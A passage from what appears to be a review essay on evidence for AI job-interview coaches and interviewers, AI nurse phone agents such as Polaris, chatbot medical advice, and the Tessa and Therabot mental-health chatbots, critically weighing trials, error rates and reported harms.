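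*A pragmatic randomized controlled trial of virtual reality job interview training* (2025) tested the program with 101 people taking trade courses in two prisons. Those given the simulator had 3.8 times the odds of finding work within six months of release, and their interview skills improved more. *Mechanism of Action for Obtaining Job Offers* pooled data on 79 trainees from four earlier trials and found that those who completed more virtual interviews had better skills afterwards. This suggests that practice helps, although more motivated trainees may simply have practised more.

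### Less is known about language-model coaches

Studies of language-model coaches mostly measure outcomes that come well before a job offer. In *Virtual Interviewers, Real Results* (2025), students who had practised technical interviews with an AI said they felt more confident and less anxious. Some thought repeated sessions could work like exposure therapy, in which people get used to what they fear.

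*Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations* (2026) compared students' faces and voices in simulated interviews before and after practice with a chatbot. Software detected more joy in their faces and more happiness in their voices the second time. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of readiness for work or success in interviews. Students might also look happier in a second interview just because they know what to expect.

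Neither study shows whether a language-model coach helps anyone get a job. Smith's trials give some reason for hope, since the basic exercise is similar. But Molly Porter's feedback follows a fixed set of eight skills, while a language model can improvise its advice and get it wrong. The people in Smith's trials also faced unusual obstacles to finding work, so a student who has already done many interviews might gain less.

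### Bad advice from a convincing coach

Mahajani, Behzadan and Chaspari (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist in Job Interview Preparation?*, tested the accuracy of AI feedback on interview answers. They gave two language models 286 answers from practice interviews and asked, for example, whether a short answer was succinct or explained too little. They scored the models' judgments on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, depending on the model and its instructions. The 663 people who rated the feedback sometimes found it irrelevant or potentially offensive.

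The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the error rates are out of date. On most measures, the raters did not clearly prefer feedback from the more accurate versions, and that finding may still hold. If candidates can't tell good advice from bad either, they have to judge a coach by something else, such as its reputation.

In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) show how much a model's reputation can affect users' judgment of it. They interviewed 42 students and later showed them feedback that supposedly came from an AI. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read about an advanced model from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles. Trained people had actually scored both groups' answers in the same way.

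Students who believed the system used the advanced model agreed more with its feedback, moved their ratings of their own answers closer to the system's, and were more willing to use the advice in future interviews. They did not report significantly more trust in the system, so asking users whether they trust a coach may not reveal how much they defer to it. The feedback was not deliberately wrong, and the study did not track the students in real interviews, so it measured deference but not the harm that could result if the advice were bad.

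The risk of false confidence is harder to assess. In Smith's 2022 trial, both confidence and skill rose, and the raters who scored skill did not know who had used the simulator. Students also report feeling readier after practising with a language model, but their skill was not checked in this way, and the Turkish pupils in the tutoring trial showed how wrong learners can be about their own progress.

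Coaching could also make candidates sound alike. Candidates in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) described using keywords and overly structured, polished answers with AI interviewers. They were adapting to the system that would judge them, and a coach that teaches everyone the same formula could make their answers more similar. But these are candidates' own accounts, and they don't show how similar the answers have become or whether anyone missed out on a job as a result.

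The scoring rules that Chu and colleagues used pose a risk for disabled candidates. Their measure of anxiety counted filler words, long pauses, repeated words and stutters, so a calm person with a stammer would score as anxious. Slow speech also raised the score, which could affect candidates who speak slowly in a second language. The study did not test how much this affects either group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, says that evaluations should cover disability and variation in language, and warns that a fluent AI interviewer may reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

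### Real interviews with 70,000 applicants

The best evidence on AI systems that interview real applicants comes from *Voice AI in Firms* by Jabarian and Henkel (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the call-centre company Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of these, 67,056 were eligible, and the experiment randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

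The AI interviewer spoke to applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as work history, career goals and willingness to work shifts. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

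| Outcome, as a share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% higher |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% higher |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% higher |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. Of the firm's recruiters, 48% had expected retention to be lower with AI and 13% had expected it to be higher.

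The retention figure is easy to misread because it includes everyone who applied. Among people who started work, 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group were still in the job after a month, which is 82% in both cases. The AI interviews got more people into work, but those people were no more likely to stay. The experiment's 6% advantage in retention is for everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started, but Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports it as the advantage among people who had started.

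Equal retention is still a good result, because it suggests that the additional recruits suited the job about as well as the others. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no fall in the productivity of those hired. The additional offers probably didn't reduce other applicants' chances either, because the firm had a steady supply of vacancies and recruiters judged each applicant against a standard instead of ranking them for a fixed number of places.

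Jabarian took an unpaid post as the recruitment firm's chief AI economist after the study ended. The firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers registered the experiment in advance.

### Why did the AI interviews lead to more offers?

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement, such as living close enough. This happened in only about 7% of the AI interviews. Some applicants may have done better with the AI simply because they got to finish the interview.

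The experiment also changed the reviewer's role, because recruiters in the human group scored interviews they had held themselves, while those in the AI group scored interviews they had only heard or read. The AI interviews received fewer low scores and more middling ones, but no more high scores. Recruiters may mark an awkward phone call more harshly when they have just sat through it than when they hear a recording. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, so they may also have considered them more carefully.

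Separating these explanations would require some recruiters to review interviews held by their human colleagues. The results show that AI interviews followed by human review worked well at this firm. They are weaker evidence that the AI asked better questions, and no evidence about how well AI would make hiring decisions.

### Applicants who chose the AI and applicants who refused it

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, because the AI could interview them whenever suited them, even straight after the invitation. In a survey, applicants rated the AI as less natural than human recruiters but about equally fair. Fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%) than with human recruiters (6.0%), although only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

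About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. The AI group still had better results on average with these applicants included. But some of them may have missed a job they would have got through a human interviewer, and the average doesn't show this.

Applicants may refuse AI interviews more often when there is no human alternative. *Better Together* (2025) describes experiments that added an AI interview to real hiring. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 invited applicants completed it. Some of the others may have found another job or lost interest, as happens with human interviews.

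Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer can hurt weaker applicants. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average, at 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. An employer who notices this could treat choosing the AI as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment once firms use the choice as information, even if applicants know that firms do this. When firms ignore the choice, applicants gain. A careful operator could offer the choice and hide it from whoever makes the decision, as the firm did for remote interviews.

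### Complaints and lawsuits

Some employers use software to assess applicants' answers as well as to ask the questions. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) say in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that AI assessment is now widespread for recorded answers, which applicants submit online without speaking to an interviewer. EU law treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI, and in the United States applicants have turned to discrimination law.

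The complaint closest to the systems discussed here concerns a Deaf Indigenous woman who sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups complained on her behalf to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They said Intuit had refused her request for human captioning in a video interview on HireVue's platform. She did not get the promotion and received feedback advising her to practise active listening. Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in the interview. If that is correct, the case is more about the refused captioning than about an AI's assessment of her.

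The best-known lawsuit is about the screening of applications, which happens before any interview. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used it. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

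In an earlier case, the EEOC accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle.

These cases can't show how often AI interviews are unfair, and only the Intuit complaint involves an interview. But they point to a gap in the Philippine experiment, because its average results would look much the same even if the system worked badly for a small number of applicants who are deaf or have a stammer.

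### One hesitant answer in both systems

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman why she left her last job. She pauses for a few seconds, then says, "I left, um, I left because my mother was ill. She's better now." The answer is honest and tells the employer what it needs to know.

A practice system using the scoring rules from Chu's experiment would count three signs of anxiety in her 13 words: a long pause, an "um" and a false start. It would divide 3 by 13 to get about 0.23, then combine that ratio with her speaking speed to produce an anxiety score. Her conciseness score would be the share of her words that are relevant, which is 10 of 13, or about 77 out of 100. The system might then advise her to pause less and avoid fillers.

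This advice could be useful if nerves are making her hard to follow. But if she paused because the subject is painful or she has a stammer, the system has misinterpreted the pause. She can ignore the advice, answer again, ask a friend or close the program without an employer knowing. The mistake does her little harm unless she believes the advice and spends the evening rehearsing a smoother answer that sounds less like her.

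Cutting filler words may not matter much to a recruiter. In the Philippine experiment's interviews held by humans, longer exchanges, richer vocabulary and more complex sentences significantly predicted who got an offer, but the number of filler words did not. These are correlations from one kind of job, but they suggest that a coach that concentrates on filler words could be training the wrong skill.

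Given the same answer, the AI in that experiment might ask whether she can now work night shifts. A recruiter later hears the pause and reads the explanation, then gives the whole interview a score of 1, 2 or 3. The recruiter can use the recording to correct errors in the transcript. The applicant can hang up, but she would probably lose her chance at the job. A wrong decision also harms her more than the firm, because the firm has thousands of other applicants and may never discover that it turned down a good one.

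If the system scores her answer and rejects her automatically, a person might never listen to the recording. She might receive a standard rejection without learning that the pause counted against her, and so have no reason to ask for a correction. A careful operator would tell applicants what the system assesses, offer another format to those who need one, and have a person review rejections.

Even a perfectly accurate AI interviewer would leave some applicants worse off, because it would reject unsuitable people whom a careless recruiter might have hired. Those applicants are harmed compared with having no system, but it is hard to blame the operator for that. A rejected applicant has a fairer complaint if a better-designed interview would have shown that they could do the job.

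## Nursing: AI agents that telephone patients

Hospitals have started using AI voice agents for phone calls that nurses usually make. These agents belong under "serve" in the list of eight purposes. The operator's client chooses the system and the user just gets the call, as in the AI job interviews, but here the user's health is at stake.

The best-documented agents come from Hippocratic AI, a Californian company whose Polaris system makes calls for hospitals and health insurers. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced the newest version, Polaris 6 Ultra, in November 2026, but the most detailed published results are for Polaris 4.

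### How a call works

Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), all at the company, describe the original design in *Polaris*. The agents do tasks that the paper calls low-risk and non-diagnostic. They check that a patient is ready for a colonoscopy, review the medicines of someone with chronic kidney disease, pass on lab results and confirm appointments. After a patient with heart failure goes home from hospital, the agent asks about breathlessness, chest pain, a dry cough and swelling, and whether the patient needs more pillows at night. It also asks about gaining more than two pounds in a day or five in a week, because sudden weight gain can mean that the body is retaining fluid.

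One language model talks with the patient, while specialist models follow the conversation, supply facts and check its replies. The first version of Polaris included specialists for medicines, lab results, diet and hospital rules. Polaris 4 has more than thirty, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026).

The medication specialist can catch errors that sound right. If the prescription is for 40 mg of the diuretic Lasix twice a day and the talking model tells the patient to take 80 mg once a day, the daily total is correct but the instruction is wrong. The lab specialist uses a normal range and a plausible range for each measurement. For systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading), these are 90 to 120 and 60 to 250. A patient who reports 500 has probably made a mistake, so the agent asks again. A reading of 190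 is plausible but worrying, so another specialist considers whether a human nurse should take over.

That decision has three stages. One model checks everything the patient says for symptoms, and has to distinguish "my neck really hurts", which may be a symptom, from a problem at work that is "a pain in the neck". If it finds a symptom, the talking model asks a fixed set of follow-up questions and a second model tracks the answers. A third model then decides whether to transfer the call. In one of the company's examples, a patient with heart failure says that their shoes don't fit. The system should recognise that the patient's ankles may be swollen with fluid because their heart failure is getting worse.

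Some specialists work in the background to avoid long silences on the line, and their results reach the talking model only at a later turn. A correction could come after the patient has heard the wrong answer. The specialists also depend on speech-to-text software. If it mistakes one drug for another, they may all be checking the wrong drug.

### The company's own safety tests

For the 2024 paper, more than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors pretended to be patients and rated their calls with Polaris. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reports its later test of 307,038 calls with 6,234 clinicians, 5,969 of them nurses. When a clinician flagged an error, the company's nurses reviewed it, and doctors settled the difficult cases.

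In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues compare versions of Polaris with human clinicians, sorting wrong advice by the harm it could have caused:

| | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong, no harm | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
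| Severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Hippocratic AI advertises Polaris 4 as "clinically safer" than the average human clinician doing the same tasks, but the last two columns are not a fair comparison. The Polaris 4 figures are for real calls, while the human figures are identical to those from the 2024 role-play. In that role-play, 60 nurses acted as patients and rated calls from both an AI and other nurses, knowing which was which. They probably made too few calls to reveal rare, severe errors by human nurses, so the zeros in the last column are weak evidence that nurses never make them.

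The company's publications also report different figures for the same version. Bhimani gives Polaris 1.0 a correct-advice rate of 96.79% and a severe-harm rate of 0.06%, while the table lists 93.23% and 0.32%. The two sets of figures may be based on different calls, but the severe-harm rates differ by a factor of five, so it is hard to say how much later versions improved.

Mukherjee and colleagues report more than 10 million real calls, so even a very low error rate would affect many people. If 0.1% of the calls contained wrong advice, about 10,000 calls would be affected. The 0.00% rate for severe harm may be a true zero, but any rate below 0.005% would round to the same figure, so up to 500 calls could have involved severe harm. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now claims more than 200 million "interactions" with patients.

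The severity ratings are based on what the agent said. If the agent wrongly reassured a patient who collapsed two days later, the company might not learn of the mistake unless someone connected the collapse with the call.

The specialist models seem to help. In the company's tests, the talking model alone had an error rate of 3.1% on medicines and 7.4% on when to involve a human. With the specialist models, these rates fell to 0.01% and 0.07%.

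Transfers to humans are rare and have become rarer. In August 2025 the agents immediately transferred 0.26% of connected calls, down from 1.22% in June, and 0.77% needed either a transfer or a human review within 24 hours, down from 3.40%. Mukherjee and colleagues present the fall as an improvement because unnecessary transfers take up nurses' time, but it is only an improvement if the worrying calls still reach a human. If the 0.07% error rate covers all calls and every error was a missed escalation, the system would have missed one case for every 11 it escalated. Some of the errors may have been unnecessary transfers, and reviewers classed every error as harmless. Still, when very few calls need a human, the error rate across all calls can be low even if the system misses a substantial share of those that do.

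### What hospitals have found

WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, uses an agent named Ana. Between September 2024 and September 2025, Ana had nearly two million conversations with patients. WellSpan's primary care call centres had been short of staff and covered only half of its practices, but with Ana they covered all of them. Ana spent about 850 hours a week talking to patients. In July 2026, Pennic (2026) reported in *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* that WellSpan was extending the agents across inpatient and outpatient care.

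Many patients never hear a whole call. Ana tried to call 11,000 patients about their normal mammogram results, reached 5,019 and completed the conversation with 2,734. Of 1,627 patients who had signed up for help preparing for a colonoscopy, 31% completed the conversation. The 460 who gave a rating put their likelihood of recommending the service at an average of 8.65 out of 10, but people who hung up early may have had a lower opinion of it.

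In another project, an AI agent phoned patients about bowel cancer screening. Of the Spanish speakers, 18.2% agreed to a home test, compared with 7.1% of the English speakers. The AI called both groups, so the result doesn't show that it persuaded more people than a Spanish-speaking nurse would have.

These results all come from the company's 2026 paper, and the studies behind them have company co-authors. The results cover contact, workload and satisfaction, which don't show whether patients became healthier. No independent trial of Polaris seems to have been published. Evidence on similar tools is also limited. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included only four studies, all of older programs that follow fixed rules.

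### Nurses' objections

Nurses have objected to AI in hospitals on several grounds. Wells and Park (2026) collected their experiences in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the report, hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for a tool's errors. The report opens with the working day of an invented nurse, drawn from real nurses' accounts, in which a patient throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" that can't understand his accent.

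Wells and Park also cite a 2024 survey from which the union National Nurses United concluded that AI undermines patient safety. Nurses can notice problems that a company's tests miss, but a survey of them can't establish how often patients are harmed. The tools Wells and Park examine in depth are for scheduling, monitoring and record-keeping, so their evidence about phone agents is mostly indirect.

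Supporters reply that nobody would otherwise make many of these calls. On the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Hippocratic AI's chief executive, Munjal Shah, argues that agents can reach people who would otherwise go without care, such as a patient who misses a lung cancer screening despite reminders. In a 2024 paper, the company blames a severe shortage of health workers. Wells and Park call the nurse shortage a myth. But even if hospitals could hire enough nurses, patients at hospitals that haven't done so still don't get a call.

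The reply works for some calls, such as those to patients with a normal mammogram, who might otherwise have received only a letter. It doesn't work for people with cancer who ring a triage line, because they have a problem now and might speak to a nurse if there were no AI. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the institute would introduce a voice agent at all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure doesn't show whether the other callers wanted to move an appointment, in which case the agent saved nurses' time, or whether some had a fever after chemotherapy and waited longer for help, which is dangerous.

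### How a call can leave a patient worse off

If nobody would otherwise have phoned, an agent that misses a symptom may leave the patient no worse off than before. But false reassurance can leave a patient worse off than if there had been no call. Someone who was about to ring the doctor about their tight shoes, for example, may decide to wait after an agent with a friendly voice has asked a long list of questions and found nothing wrong.

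In the company's tests, Polaris has given wrong advice about medicines and made mistakes about when to involve a human. There seems to be no published case of a Polaris call seriously injuring a patient, but this is weak evidence of safety because there is so little independent research.

Some errors start in speech recognition. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of software that transcribes the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter C. They say that ordinary Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of medication names wrong. Their own system still had a 7.3% error rate on medical speech. Asking the patient to repeat or confirm a word should catch many of these errors, but a patient who is tired or hard of hearing may confirm the wrong word.

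Patients may also tell a machine more or less than they would tell a nurse. In the 2024 role-play, nurses acting as patients reported feeling comfortable confiding in the AI in 88.9% of ratings, compared with 88.8% for human nurses. They felt slightly less listened to by the AI. But they were playing invented patients and had no secrets of their own to protect, so the result doesn't show whether a real patient would admit, for example, to drinking again.

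There is better evidence that staff can rely too much on AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with help from a language model. The invitation did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. The same could happen to a nurse who reads an AI's summaries of its calls, although the experiment did not test this. Bhimani says more than 95% of calls run on "auto-pilot", so there may be no one checking most of them as they happen.

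Nearly all of these harms occur when an agent fails at its purpose, and a more accurate agent would cause fewer of them. Warmth could also do harm as a side effect of the design, by making mistaken reassurance more convincing. Hippocratic AI trains its agents to sound empathetic and to remember earlier calls. Each additional reference to an earlier call was associated with about two and a half more minutes of conversation, but no change in satisfaction. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the longer calls as a sign of engagement, although longer calls also leave more time for such references. Shah refuses to call the agents nurses, and has described a hospice project in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed.

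### A trial of chatbots and their users

Polaris phones patients and asks them questions, whereas people who consult a general-purpose chatbot have to decide for themselves what to say. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well consulting a chatbot works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial in Nature Medicine with 1,298 people in the UK.

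Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, then chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

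When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than the people using the models at naming conditions, and about as well at choosing the right action. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

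The conversations show where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model. In round numbers, out of 100 cases:

- 95 produced a relevant condition when the model had the whole scenario.
- 69 did so when a participant described the problem in conversation.
- Fewer than 35 had a relevant condition in the participant's final answer.

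The first loss happened partly because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones than if they had picked at random.

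Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and take a painkiller, which could have been fatal for a real patient, and told the other to go to hospital at once. The second had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The New York Times, 2026).

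The participants were not ill, and were paid a small amount to work from a written scenario. Real patients can feel their own symptoms and have more reason to ask another question, but they may also be frightened or confused. The trial shows that these chatbots did not help people in this task, but it can't show how often real users come to harm.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

The trial ran in 2024, and its models are far behind those of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models and human users, though several studies have tested newer models without human users.

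In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 answered patients' questions about breathing problems better than the two other models tested. But all three missed warning signs and underestimated the urgency of some cases, especially the most dangerous ones.

How researchers ask the question may also matter. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that this study made the chatbot choose from four lettered answers and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. They tested five newer models with both exam-style prompts and messages like those a patient might write. This is a fairer test of the models, but it doesn't measure how people interpret the replies.

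Better questions from the chatbot could reduce the first loss in Bean's trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that models should ask for the key facts before giving advice, as doctors do. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, where doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### Who should play the patient?

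Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. The models did well on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In some cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Language models playing the patients did better than the human participants, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Adam Mahdi, a co-author, said in an Oxford Internet Institute statement that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

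This is also a problem for Hippocratic AI's tests, because the people playing patients were nurses and doctors. A nurse acting as a heart patient, unlike many real patients, knows that swollen ankles matter and can recognise bad advice. The company has since studied millions of real calls, but its reviewers can only judge the information that patients gave.

Polaris has an advantage over the chatbots in Bean's trial because it asks about the important symptoms instead of waiting for patients to mention them. It should therefore miss fewer symptoms, but patients may still misunderstand the advice or not follow it.

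A better test would follow patients after the call to see whether they took the right dose and got help when they needed it. A hospital that can't phone everyone could randomly assign patients to a call from the agent, a call from a nurse or the usual letter, then compare how the three groups fare.

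## Counselling: the Tessa eating-disorder chatbot and the Therabot trial

Counselling chatbots, like nurse agents, belong under "serve". Mistakes in counselling can be harder to spot, since an accurate, friendly reply may still be bad for the person who reads it. The best-known example is Tessa, a chatbot that an American charity offered to people worried about eating disorders.

### A script for women at risk

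A group of psychologists built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). They already had an online course that taught women to question the ideal of thinness, and it worked better when human moderators encouraged the participants. Moderators were too expensive for a large audience, so the team scripted a chatbot to do part of the moderators' job. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the script, which had an introduction and eight short conversations on topics such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. Tessa chose its replies from prewritten text.

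The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The team screened out women who seemed to have one already and referred them to other help, including NEDA's helpline.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 700 women. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by about 0.2 standard deviations more among women given the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The chatbot group's odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high, but the two groups did not differ in depression or anxiety.

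Although Tessa followed a fixed script, some of its replies were inappropriate. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user's "healthy eating" goal suggested they were restricting food, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. Chan and colleagues found these exchanges by reading transcripts, which took at most 60 hours over six months, and replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. They recommended continuing to read transcripts even after the program was finished, because later changes could introduce new faults.

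### The helpline closes and Tessa changes

NEDA had run its helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in the last full year. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many people were in crisis. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply could take 6 to 11 days.

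In March 2023 NEDA told the helpline's staff that it would lay them off, four days after they gave formal notice of their vote to unionise. NEDA denied that the union was the reason and cited its legal liability and volunteers' lack of crisis training. It told volunteers it would "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa, though its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said the two decisions were separate. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team behind Tessa, said the chatbot was not meant to be a listening ear like the helpline. Tessa's course was for people without an eating disorder, but NEDA was now offering it to an audience that included many who had one.

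Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her tips on losing weight and cutting calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The tips reminded her of what she had heard when she was put on a Weight Watchers diet at age ten.

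Many people could read such tips without harm. But for someone with an eating disorder, counting calories and restricting food may be symptoms of the illness, and advice to do more of both can make it worse. The advice may also be harder to dismiss when it comes from a charity that exists to help people recover.

NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. In 2022, Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, had added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers to users' questions. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, but Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about it. Fitzsimmons-Craft had also believed that Tessa could only give prewritten answers.

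The upgrade may not explain all the bad advice. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it.

These reports are strong evidence that Tessa failed at its purpose, but they don't identify anyone whose illness got worse because of it. Maxwell was testing the chatbot and recognised the danger, but a teenager with nobody else to ask might not have.

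### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson, a co-author of the paper on Tessa's script, later led a trial of Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that generates all its own replies. The team trained a language model on mental health dialogues curated by experts. The project took more than 100,000 hours of human work, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

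In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Users spent an average of about six hours on it.

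Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the average change among Therabot users after eight weeks:

| Group | Measure | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | Depressive symptoms | 51% |
| Generalised anxiety | Anxiety symptoms | 31% |
| High risk of an eating disorder | Concerns about body image and weight | 19% |

These percentages measure the change in users' symptoms since the start of the trial, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. If depression symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot could account for only about 31 of the 51 percentage points. Therabot users did improve significantly more than people on the waiting list, so the chatbot, or something that came with it, probably helped.

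In the Therabot trial, clinical staff read the chatbot's replies after participants had received them and contacted anyone who had received a bad one. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The researchers had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot used by people without some of the most dangerous symptoms.

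Michael Heinz, the first author of the Therabot trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning that such systems, without a clinician overseeing them, can become dangerous to people in crisis.

Tessa's failure is hard to blame on generative AI alone, since Therabot also composed its replies and helped people at risk of eating disorders. But the Dartmouth team tested the same system that its users got, whereas the Tessa trial tested an earlier version than the one people used in 2023.

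### What a waiting list can't show

People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated yet. Therabot users had daily prompts, something new to try and a reason to expect improvement, all of which can affect how people answer a mood questionnaire. A diary app with daily reminders might have produced some of the same benefit.

Jacobson said the results were comparable to those of the best cognitive therapy from outpatient providers. Nobody in the Therabot trial was assigned to a human therapist, so his comparison relies on other studies, which may have had different patients. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial that did compare a chatbot with human-delivered therapy, but the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*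 describes a trial that compared versions of the chatbot Woebot with and without generative AI. That design isolates what generative AI adds, but the trial lasted only two weeks.

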